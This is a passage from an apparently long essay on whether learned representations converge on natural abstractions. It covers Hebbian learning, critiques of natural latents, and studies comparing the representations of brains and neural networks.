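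The guarantee is about translation and depends on strong assumptions. The learners must agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and both latents must explain the whole relation between those parts. A natural latent doesn't always exist. Even when it does, Bob might store a complete record of X₁ and never calculate Alice's latent, so finding it inside him could be hard. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they do not prove, is that many learners will represent natural latents explicitly, because these are the smallest summaries that connect the parts and a learner can still infer them when an input fails.

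### Ten sensors and an unrelated signal

Suppose ten sensors each respond to a common cause z, which has variance 1, plus independent noise with variance 0.5, and all these quantities are Gaussian. Each sensor then has variance 1.5, and any two have covariance 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 1, …, 1) gives 1.5 + 9 × 1 = 10.5 in every entry, so this vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10.5. Every perpendicular direction has eigenvalue 0.5.

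A neuron that follows Oja's rule therefore learns equal weights, so its output is proportional to the average of the sensors. Averaging cancels most of the private noise. The average has a variance of 1.05, of which 1 comes from the common cause.

The common cause satisfies mediation exactly, because only private noise remains once we know z. Redundancy is poor for single sensors, which correlate with each other at only 0.67. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observables in such cases. If we divide the sensors into two groups of five, the group averages correlate at 0.91, and with two groups of 500 they would correlate at 0.999. The neuron's output also nearly satisfies mediation, since knowing it reduces the covariance between any two sensors from 1 to −0.05. In this world, a Hebbian neuron estimates something close to a natural latent.

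If we add an eleventh sensor with a variance of 20 that is independent of the others, the largest eigenvalue becomes 20 and the neuron learns to copy the new sensor. Its output then carries no information about the other ten, so knowing it leaves the covariance between any two of them at 1. But the natural latent is still z, because whichever group we put the new sensor in, z still makes the groups independent and can still be estimated from each.

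Finally, dividing every sensor's signal by its standard deviation gives all eleven a variance of 1. The original ten then have covariances of 1/1.5 = 0.67, and their largest eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.67 = 7.

| Inputs | Eigenvalue of the common cause's direction | Eigenvalue of the unrelated sensor | What the neuron learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sensors | 10.5 | – | The common cause |
| Ten sensors and an unrelated one | 10.5 | 20 | The unrelated sensor |
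| All eleven, rescaled to variance 1 | 7 | 1 | The common cause |

The last two rows describe the same world and differ only in the sensors' gain, meaning how strongly they respond to a given change. Halving the unrelated sensor's gain would be enough to change the outcome, because it would reduce that sensor's variance from 20 to 5. A Hebbian neuron's learning therefore depends on the gain of the senses as well as on the world. A natural latent doesn't depend on gain, because multiplying a signal by a constant leaves its information unchanged.

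Even with equal gains, the body affects what a neuron learns. If 20 more sensors shared a different cause, with the same proportion of noise, their eigenvalue after rescaling would be 13.7, and a single neuron would learn their cause instead. The number of receptors an animal has for each cause would then determine what the neuron represents.

The problem is less severe in a layer with enough neurons. With Sanger's rule, a second neuron would learn the common cause even if the first copied the unrelated sensor. Whitening would make the problem worse, because a linear Hebbian neuron would then no longer favor the common cause. A BCM-type neuron is insensitive to gain but favors non-Gaussian signals, so it would still learn the wrong signal if the unrelated one were sparse and the common cause Gaussian.

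### From variance to shared information

The Hebbian argument is incomplete without a reason to think that directions of high variance are abstractions. Nellessen and Kirchner planned to give one by connecting variance with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In their mathematical post, they considered this connection crucial but left it for later posts.

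In a simple case the connection is easy to derive. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the weight vector has length 1, and the neuron adds noise with a variance of 1 to its output. If the weighted sum of the inputs has variance v, the output carries

I = ½ log₂(1 + v)

bits about the inputs. This rises with v, so the first principal component is the most informative single number the neuron could report about its own inputs. In the example with eleven sensors, the average of the ten related sensors gives 1.8 bits and the unrelated sensor gives 2.2.

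However, a natural abstraction has to be informative about something else. Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* defines abstraction by the information one part of a system carries about distant parts. The unrelated sensor scores zero by this measure, while five of the related sensors carry 1.3 bits about the other five. Maximising information about the input is therefore not the same as finding an abstraction, and Nellessen and Kirchner's planned connection would not have been enough to show that the learned features are natural abstractions.

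Their argument is strongest when the directions with the most variance are also the ones that many inputs share. If all of a neuron's inputs have similar variances, a direction can have far more variance than any single input only if many inputs share it. Photoreceptors of the same type that receive light from neighbouring parts of a scene may have roughly similar variances. The inputs to a neuron that combines sight, sound and signals from elsewhere in the brain probably don't, unless something equalises them.

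A learner can also ignore private variance by using only the covariances between two groups of inputs. The unrelated sensor then has zero covariance with every sensor in the other group, however large its variance. Learning rules that predict one part of the input from another, such as CLAPP, work in roughly this way.

Natural latents can also exist across time. Wentworth and Lorell describe a system in which part of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period, while the rest becomes effectively random. The part that stays the same is then an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. Slow feature analysis and the trace rule are meant to extract much the same thing, so they seem more promising than principal components as an account of how synapses could learn natural abstractions. The experiment with rats raised on scrambled films is the best evidence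 that the cortex uses this sort of regularity, although the rats' complex cells still responded to edges and not to objects.

Finding a common cause doesn't establish what it is. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains covariances by a few latent variables. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that researchers name these variables and then treat them as real. In his view, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for the correlations among certain tests, although a latent variable can still be a useful stand-in for something in a theory.

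### The choice of variables

*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates two claims that are often conflated: that many learners use similar abstractions, and that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Its critique is mostly about the second claim and Wentworth's progress in supporting it.

One difficulty is that redundancy doesn't pick out individual concepts. Any small patch of a rotating gear reveals the gear's speed ω and its temperature T, but it also reveals ωT, ωT² and any other combination of the two. The hypothesis requires learners to use speed and temperature separately, or at least to choose from a small, discrete set of options. The 2025 theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees only that learners can translate the information as a whole. A commenter on *Natural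 Latents: The Concepts* (2024) also treats the choice of axes as a separate question, and expects the answer to come from abstractions that stay the same under many choices.

The definitions also depend on which variables we treat as the parts of the system. In the sensor example, we could describe the ten readings by their average and nine independent differences between them. This description contains the same information, but its ten variables are all independent. The only natural latent across them is a constant, and only the average carries information about the common cause.

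Wentworth replied that physics gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world, because causes act locally. A learner's senses will not normally combine five distant places into one variable. One critic objected that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is reasonable but not local. For a brain, Wentworth's reply is fairly persuasive at the retina, where each photoreceptor samples one place. It is weaker for later layers, whose inputs are mixtures that earlier neurons have learned.

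A second comment on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raises another problem, which concerns structure that exists only in combinations. In the earlier example of three pixels, where x₃ = x₁x₂, no single pixel gives any information about either of the others, so only a constant could satisfy redundancy, and a constant does not satisfy mediation. The three pixels therefore have no natural latent, although a nonlinear Hebbian neuron can learn the pattern. Grouping x₁ and x₂ together makes x₃ the natural latent between that pair and the remaining pixel, while grouping x₂ and x₃ makes x₁ the natural latent. So two learners that group the pixels differently could agree on every prediction and still have unrelated latents.

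Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the existing theorems applied only in infinite limits and that the research programme had produced few experiments. Wentworth largely accepted these criticisms and admitted he had overstated the case for expecting abstractions to be low-dimensional. The 2025 paper addresses the objection about limits by giving error bounds for finite systems, but its examples are gases, coins and dice, so it does not show that trees or people are natural latents.

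### Senses and goals

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that two systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are similar. A system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", while one with a black-and-white camera cannot. The sensor example supports a stronger version of this point, since two learners with the same sensors can learn different features merely because their gains differ.

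In Harwood's other main example, which concerns goals, an agent plays a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels and can flip one pixel at a time. If it scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, a short program for playing the game will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". If the score depends on the outer rim and the middle square, the program will use those concepts instead. An agent with unlimited memory could follow a separate rule for every pixel and need no abstractions. Harwood concludes that systems converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, which is much weaker than the claim that a "wide variety" of systems will converge.

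The game is a weak test of the hypothesis, though, because its pixels start in a random configuration. If the pixels are independent, no non-trivial natural latent connects them, and categories can come only from the score. One commenter similarly said that "top half" belongs to the agent's goal, not to its environment, and that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's actions. An experiment that separates the influence of goals from that of the environment needs a world with strong regularities that are irrelevant to the agent's goals.

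Another commenter agreed that learners need similar environments to converge on the same abstractions, but argued that sufficiently capable learners don't need similar senses or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. On this view, the world has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weak learners use different subsets of it, depending on their senses and goals, and very capable learners use nearly all of it. Reasoning without these abstractions is possible but takes far more computation or data. The commenter said that if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals didn't converge, that would falsify the hypothesis.

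This reply fits the sensor example quite well, because a learner with one neuron follows the unrelated sensor, while a learner with two can also represent the common cause. But if only very capable learners converge, an animal whose concepts differ from ours is not evidence against the hypothesis, and simple Hebbian circuits are a poor place to look for evidence for it.

Another reply is that deaf-blind people, some of whom learn to understand speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face, can use the same concepts as everyone else despite having very different sensory input. This is good evidence that particular senses aren't necessary for learning these concepts. It is weaker evidence about the world's role, because deaf-blind people have human brains and learn from people who already have the concepts.

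A commenter on *Wittgenstein's Language Games* (2023) suggests that some concepts may depend on purpose, whatever the senses are like. "Food" groups together things that look nothing alike, and what counts as food differs between a cow and a cat. Even basic categories may not be obvious to everyone. According to a comment on Nellessen and Kirchner's introductory post, most preliterate cultures have a word for "tree" but none for "plant" or "animal". People can have a concept without a word for it, but the missing words are a reason not to assume that every familiar category is natural.

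### Convergence under shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* attributes convergence to shared pressures, some of which apply to every learner. Computation uses energy, so a compact description is nearly always an advantage. An apple has around 10²⁵ atomic degrees of freedom, but its position, momentum and a few other numbers are enough for most purposes. The post therefore predicts that even aliens would have arithmetic and some notion of objects. It is more tentative about concepts that depend on the details of a learner's design.

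The best evidence against the view that learned features are natural abstractions comes from image classifiers. A network can label photographs of apples as people do, yet a change that people can barely see may make it classify an apple as a toaster with high confidence. The network's concept therefore matches the human one on ordinary photographs but not on images optimised to cause errors.

Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers that view each image at several resolutions at once and have to give consistent answers. These classifiers were harder to fool than ordinary ones, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, the optimisation made it green and added spikes. Human-like categories thus seem to depend on the network's design as well as on the images. A defender of natural abstractions could answer that the ordinary classifier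 failed to learn the natural concept and the better design succeeded. Deciding between these accounts would require knowing whether very different designs learn the same concept once all of them are hard to fool.

In the comments, one reader questioned whether the two hypotheses differ. If the only pressures needed for convergence are to predict well and to use few resources, the convergent abstractions would be natural in the sense that matters, because nearly every learner faces those pressures. The hypotheses differ only if convergence also requires something less universal, such as a particular architecture or a human-like social life.

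Commenters also disagreed about whether natural clusters require a natural way of measuring similarity. One argued that they do, because colours that lie close together in one coordinate system, such as the amounts of red, green and blue, may lie further apart in another, such as hue, saturation and lightness. Another replied that definitions based on information avoid the problem, because reversible changes of coordinates leave information unchanged. This is a good defence of natural latents, but it doesn't apply to Oja's rule, because a linear Hebbian neuron responds to variances, which change with the coordinates.

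Much of the agreement among current AI systems may also come from their data. People took the photographs and wrote the text that these systems learn from, using instruments designed around human senses. Combining more datasets of this kind would broaden the evidence, but people would still have chosen what to measure. Physics gives another reason to doubt that all learners must reach the same concepts, since the best description of a system can change with scale. For instance, ray optics predicts infinite brightness where light rays focus, and explaining the patterns that actually appear there requires ideas from wave optics as well. A learner at a very different scale might have concepts with no human counterpart.

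This argument is compatible with extensive agreement among learners at the human scale, which could be enough for many uses in alignment. But the agreement would then depend on AI developers continuing to train systems on human data. Animals provide slightly more independent evidence, because no photographer chooses what a mouse sees. They still share our physical scale and much of our evolutionary history.

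The dispute is partly about the word "natural". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a sense in which some properties are more natural than others regardless of anyone's interests, and would be even if intelligent life had never existed. Nellessen and Kirchner come close to this sense when they say the hypothesis leads us to expect universals in the things themselves. Convergence among learners could be evidence for such properties, but it could also occur without them.

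### Findings that would favour each view

Recordings from brains could help to separate these positions, though some of them make predictions only about learners far more capable than a mouse.

| View | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Hebbian learning leads to natural abstractions | The high-variance components of neurons' natural inputs also predict distant parts of the scene, and the neurons learn those components |
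| The world fixes the abstractions | Animals with different senses and goals represent the same common causes, even when other signals have more variance |
| Abstractions depend on senses and goals | Animals with the same experience but different rewards form different categories and keep them after learning many other tasks |
| Abstractions converge under shared pressures | Species agree about ordinary images but disagree about images optimised to change the responses of one species' neurons |

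There is some evidence for both views. Zhong and colleagues' results in unrewarded mice suggest that goals aren't necessary for learning to distinguish textures. But the patches of cortex that respond to artificial symbols in trained monkeys suggest that goals can influence which categories the cortex represents.

The sensor example suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could raise animals in a virtual world where many weak cues, such as faint sounds and small movements, share a cause, while one strong flicker varies independently. A neuron that learns the first principal component should follow the flicker, while one that learns what the cues have in common should follow their cause. Weakening the flicker for a second group would change the variances but not the natural latent, and so show whether gain determines what the neurons learn.

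The results would be harder to interpret if existing categories influenced the signals that neurons learn from. Barrett and Miller (2026) argue in *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain* that categorisation occurs from the beginning of signal processing, rather than as the final stage of perception. If so, a neuron's input would reflect the animal's categories as well as the scene, and experimenters would have to measure that input in the brain instead of calculating it from the images on the screen.

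Researchers could also test the two conditions on features that neurons already represent. To test redundancy, they could hide different parts of a scene and check whether the rest still reveals the feature. To test mediation, they could check whether distant parts of the scene are statistically independent once the feature is known. A feature that people recognise could still fail both tests. The features from Passi and colleagues' network would be a convenient starting point, because researchers can calculate their values for any photograph.

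## Whether brains and artificial networks converge

Premise 5 is that other learners in the same world will share the abstractions that brains learn. Researchers have looked for such agreement between people, between artificial networks, and between networks and brains. A neuron in one brain has no known counterpart in another brain or in a network, so researchers have to compare whole patterns of activity. Their method of comparison can determine the result.

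### Two ways to compare a brain with a network

In representational similarity analysis, the method O'Doherty and colleagues used with infants, researchers usually calculate the dissimilarity of two images as

d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the pattern of activity that image i evokes and r is the correlation between two patterns. In fMRI, a pattern consists of the responses of many small volumes of brain, called voxels. With 720 images there are 258,840 pairs. The final score is the correlation between the two systems' lists of dissimilarities, often a rank correlation, which uses only their order.

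The other common method is linear prediction, which Passi and colleagues used to estimate brain responses y from a network's features x. Ridge regression, a standard version, chooses weights w that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ|w|²

The second term discourages large weights, which would fit noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies of language models and found that 22 used this kind of linear prediction.

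Representational similarity analysis can be misleading when units differ in average activity. Suppose three units respond to one image with (1, −1, c) and to another with (−1, 1, c). Only the first two units respond differently to the two images.

| c | Correlation between the patterns | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The third unit carries no information about which image is in view, yet its activity can make two opposite patterns look nearly identical. Subtracting each unit's average over the images would solve this, but not every study does this.

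Similarity measures can also miss differences between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues changed how the units of a network for handwritten digits were organised. Representational similarity analysis and two related measures gave statistically unchanged scores, although the networks differed in their wiring and in which parts of the input influenced them.

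Linear prediction has the opposite weakness, because it can succeed using only a small part of a network. If one faint feature follows a voxel's activity and a thousand strong features are unrelated to it, the fitted weights can rely on the faint one alone. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes simulations by Han and colleagues in which an artificial network took the place of the brain. Linear regression identified most of the networks correctly, but not all, even though the right architecture was among the candidates and the simulated recordings contained no noise.

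Neither method can show that two systems use the same variables. If one network has separate units for height and brightness, and another has the same pair rotated by 45° so that each unit mixes the two, ridge regression predicts a voxel equally well from either network, and the ordinary distances between images are the same in both. A high score therefore doesn't answer Chan, Lang and Jenner's question of whether learners divide shared information into the same concepts.

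### Matching eight people without shared images

People who look at the same photographs have similar patterns of brain activity, but most methods that show this use the shared photographs to align one person's responses with another's. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) asked whether the layout of each person's responses is distinctive enough to align them without using the shared photographs.

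One study used fMRI data from eight people who had each seen up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each. The researchers trained a separate encoder for each person to turn brain responses into a shorter code. The encoder gave more weight to reliable voxels, reduced the data with principal component analysis, and learned to produce similar codes for repeated views of a photograph and different codes for different photographs. It used no features from an artificial vision model and no data from the other people.

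The researchers then grouped each person's codes into clusters and matched clusters between two people by comparing how similar the clusters were to one another within each person. If three clusters form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 in both people, the triangles fit together in only one way. Equilateral triangles would fit in six ways, so the method needs an irregular layout. The researchers used the matched clusters to make a first alignment, then refined it by repeatedly pairing each code with its nearest neighbours in the other person's space. They allowed only rotations and reflections, which preserve distances, so they couldn't force a match by stretching one space.

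To test the result, they took 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that were not used in training. They rotated one person's code for each photograph into another person's space, then ranked the second person's 515 codes by how close they were to the rotated code.

| Method | Mean rank of the correct photograph | Correct photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 258 | 0.2% |
| Simpler codes, no alignment | 189.28 | 0.7% |
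| Rotation learned without shared photographs | 2.70 | 78% |
| Rotations combined into one space for all eight people | 2.11 | 82% |
| Ridge regression with shared photographs | 1.64 | 89% |

This is strong evidence that the people's responses had a similar layout. Using the same type of encoder for everyone may have made the spaces more alike, as Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge, but the encoder had no information about which of one person's photographs corresponded to which of another's. They also point out that good retrieval doesn't prove that the distances match exactly.

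The photographs used for training differed from person to person, but they all came from one collection. More importantly, all eight people had human brains and years of human experience. We would expect this result if the world fixes abstractions for every learner, but also if human genes or surroundings fix them. Premise 5 requires agreement between learners that are much less alike.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also tried four artificial networks as sources. This time they fitted the mapping with matching pairs of network and brain responses, which should have made the task easier. With a mapping close to a pure rotation, the best network placed the correct photograph at a mean rank of 13.33. Ridge regression, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, improved the best mean rank to 5.86, but using other people's brains as sources still gave a better result, 2.11. The networks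 evidently contained much of the same information about the photographs as the brains did, but arranged it differently.

### Dimensions that many networks share

Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner looked for the part of a network's representation that doesn't depend on how the network was built. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different architectures and training tasks. They scored each dimension's universality by how well other networks' features could predict it, and separately measured how well it matched human fMRI responses.

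The universal dimensions matched the brain best. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions, its representational similarity to the human brain changed little. Some of the universal dimensions in later layers seemed to represent high-level meaning as well as visual detail.

These results make it unlikely that the match with the brain comes from one architecture or task. They are more relevant to premise 5 than a single overall score because they relate the dimensions networks share with each other to those they share with the brain. If similar training tasks had caused the match, dimensions specific to certain tasks should have matched the brain best.

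The reduction to fewer than ten dimensions is harder to interpret. It could mean that brains and networks share a small core of features, or that the measure is barely sensitive to the other dimensions. For example, if ten dimensions have a variance of 10 each and another 990 have a variance of 0.01 each, the ten account for 91% of the average squared distance between images. Removing the other 990 would hardly change the similarity score, even if they were needed to distinguish an oak from a beech.

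Varying the architecture and the task also can't separate features that the world imposes on every learner from features that are common in photographs.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current debate began in 2024, when Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are different shadows of the same world, so a vision network and a language network should become more alike as each gets better at modelling that world.

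López-Cardona and colleagues summarise several reasons Huh and colleagues gave for expecting convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that can do many tasks. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly. Many learners might therefore agree, but their agreement could come from their own bias towards simplicity as well as from the structure of the world.

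To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest neighbours. Take n items, such as photographs with captions, and find each item's k nearest neighbours in each of two networks. The score is

m = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two sets of neighbours of item i. If k is 10 and the networks share three neighbours for the average item, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models agreed more, even between vision and language.

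If brains also approach this model of reality, better networks should match brains better. López-Cardona and colleagues concluded that the studies they reviewed support this prediction. In one of those studies, the accuracy of predicted brain responses rose with the logarithm of the language model's size. But a larger model also gives the linear regression that predicts those responses more features to use, which could raise accuracy on its own. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. Improvement with scale alone is therefore weak evidence that networks and brains are converging.

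### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a related problem in comparisons between networks. One popular measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two networks' features for the same items, with each feature's average subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

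Two unrelated networks should score 0, but with a limited number of items, n, some of their features will correlate by chance. If each network has d independent features of equal variance, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). The table compares this score with the chance score for ten mutual nearest neighbours, using 1,000 items.

| Features in each network | Chance score, CKA | Chance score, mutual neighbours |
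|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

When measured by CKA, wider networks can therefore appear to converge even if they have nothing in common. Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer networks gives 144 chances to find a high score, and comparing two 48-layer networks gives 2,304. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average in the smaller search and 3.5 in the larger one.

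Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one network, so that a photograph no longer corresponds to its caption. They repeated the comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffled versions and found a threshold that chance scores rarely exceed. The corrected score is 0 at or below this threshold and still has a maximum of 1. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

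After this correction, most of the convergence on global measures such as CKA disappeared. Vision and language networks were still significantly similar in which items were near neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

Shuffling can rule out similarity that arises by chance, but it can't identify what causes the rest. Two networks could be similar enough to pass the test because they learned about the same world, or because people wrote captions and took photographs with the same categories in mind.

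### Neighbours without distances

The contrast between local and global measures may be misleading because mutual nearest neighbours, a local measure, ignores distances, while CKA, a global one, depends on numerical similarities. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences by constructing a global measure that ignores distances.

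Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for 1,000 items has 999 links, and the score is the proportion of links that two networks' trees have in common. To bring distances back in, they gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the lengths of the link in the two networks after rescaling. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. They used the same weights for the neighbours in the local measure.

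After correction for chance, more capable vision and language networks matched more closely on both neighbours and tree links. As You and colleagues required distances to match more closely, the scores fell and more capable networks had less of an advantage, again on both measures. They found the same pattern with video and text. The networks therefore seem to converge on which items are related, at more than one scale, and much less on the exact distances between them.

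Two details limit this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least about half of its links are local, and the global measure overlaps with the local one. The distance test is also very demanding. If a link is 1% longer in one network than in the other, its weight is 0.99 at the tolerant setting (τ = 1), 0.37 at the moderate one (τ = 0.01), and almost 0 at the strict one (τ = 0.0001). Distances that differ only slightly can therefore fail the strict test, so failing it doesn't show that they are unrelated.

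Agreement about neighbours could be enough for natural abstractions. Two learners that both place oaks near beeches and far from lamp posts might share something like the category "tree", even if they disagree about how different an oak is from a beech. But these comparisons used ordinary images and text, so they can't test the convergent abstraction position, according to which learners that agree in ordinary cases may disagree under optimisation.

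### Whether the learning rule matters

If convergence depended on a local learning rule, networks trained with such rules should resemble the brain more than networks trained by backpropagation do. Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, tested this prediction in a series of preprints that later corrections have changed substantially.

Leutenegger compared backpropagation with three alternatives in small networks, which had three convolutional layers and learned from 8,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. One alternative, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights instead of the forward weights. In another, predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and learns from its own prediction errors. The third was a form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The brain data were fMRI responses from three people who had looked at 720 photographs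 of objects.

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) first reported that training made every network less similar to V1, but that predictive coding and spike timing preserved more similarity than backpropagation. A software defect had caused this difference. These networks rescale each unit's activity using an average and variance stored during training. The defect made the predictive-coding and spike-timing networks use the statistics of each batch of test images instead, which hid the changes the study was meant to measure. After the defect was fixed, predictive coding lost more similarity than backpropagation, and Leutenegger withdrew the claim about local rules.

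The claim that training lowers similarity to V1 did not hold up either. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, cited earlier for an untrained network that resembled V1 more than a trained one did, now carries a revision note that this result is not robust. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), the untrained network's advantage appeared when the test images were 224 pixels wide but not when they were 32 pixels wide, the size used in training.

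In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, Leutenegger (2026) then traced the untrained network's advantage mainly to the problem in the three-unit example. The voxels had an average pattern of activity that was present for every photograph. With this pattern left in, the dissimilarities mostly reflected how strongly V1 responded to each photograph, which depends on the photograph's contrast. The untrained network's dissimilarities depended on overall response strength even more than the trained network's did, so its table matched V1's for a reason that had little to do with the photographs' content.

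| Comparison at V1 | Untrained network's score minus backpropagation's |
|---|---|
| Three people, original similarity analysis | +0.030 |
| Same, with the session's average brain pattern removed | +0.005 |
| Original analysis, with the networks' units standardised | −0.011 |
| Eight other people, with the average brain pattern left in | +0.116 |
| Same, with response strength removed from both tables | −0.009 |
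| Three people, linear prediction | −0.021 to −0.045 |

In the data from three people, the result still depended on other analysis choices. Of 28 distinct similarity analyses, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine the trained one, and 14 neither. In the data from the other eight people, with the standard normalisation for that dataset, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network. Linear prediction favoured the trained network in both datasets.

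Backpropagation also predicted V1 better than the three alternative rules did in the data from three people. But this is weak evidence about learning rules, because a simple description of each photograph's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks did. The backpropagation network may also have matched V1 better because it had learned its task better, and not because of its learning rule. It classified 75% of test images correctly, compared with 57% for spike timing and predictive coding and 39% for feedback alignment.

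A modest effect of training remains in the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to objects. The backpropagation network matched this area better than the untrained network by 0.011, or by 0.007 with standardised units. The difference was positive in all 36 versions of the analysis, but its confidence interval excluded zero in only 20. It disappeared when the photographs contained no more detail than a 32-pixel image, and none of six larger networks showed it clearly in all four versions that Leutenegger tested. The networks trained with predictive coding and spike timing also matched this area better than the untrained network, and the trained networks did not differ significantly from one another. That comparison has not been re-examined in the same way, and the data are too noisy to conclude that the rules are equivalent.

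Other work also suggests that similar representations don't require the same learning rule. Passi and Bonner (2025) and the later study that used principal components in every layer both improved a network's match with the brain without backpropagation. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked in the brain for the error signals that backpropagation would produce. The signals' order and location differed from what a biologically plausible version of backpropagation predicts. The researchers concluded that brains and deep networks may have similar content but probably learn it by different mechanisms.

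This supports premise 5 but weakens the argument that leads to it. If very different rules can produce similar representations, convergence doesn't depend on how synapses learn, so evidence that synapses are Hebbian adds little to the case for convergence.

### The world or something else in common

According to Premise 5, learners agree because they share a world. Their agreement could also come from similar training data, similar architecture or genes, or the way researchers measure it. Each study rules out only some of these alternatives.

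| Study | Shared data | Shared architecture or genes | The measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcos-Manchón and colleagues | Rules out a need for shared photographs, but not similar experience | Still possible, since all the brains were human | Rules out chance, but the common encoder may contribute |
| Chen and Bonner | Still possible | Rules out dependence on one architecture or task | May miss dimensions with little variance |
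| Gröger and colleagues | Still possible, since people made both the images and the text | Less likely, since vision and language networks differ | Rules out chance effects of width and depth |
| You and colleagues | Still possible, for the same reason | Less likely, for the same reason | Also separates scale from distance |
| Leutenegger | Still possible | Can't explain differences between trained and untrained networks of one design | Explains most of the untrained network's advantage at V1 |

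These studies do less to rule out shared data than any other alternative explanation. The effect of shared data is hard to separate from the effect of the world itself, because the data come from the world. Captions make this even harder, because a language network trained on them receives human categories directly.

An experiment could vary the world and the learner separately. Researchers could build two simulated worlds in which different things tend to occur together, and train two very different kinds of network in each. The training images would come from a camera that moves without a human choosing what to film. Researchers could then show all four networks the same test scenes and compare their neighbourhoods, with the correction for chance. If the world determines the abstractions, different designs trained in the same world should agree more than copies of one design trained in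 different worlds. The reverse result would mean that design matters more, at least for networks of that size and worlds of that complexity.
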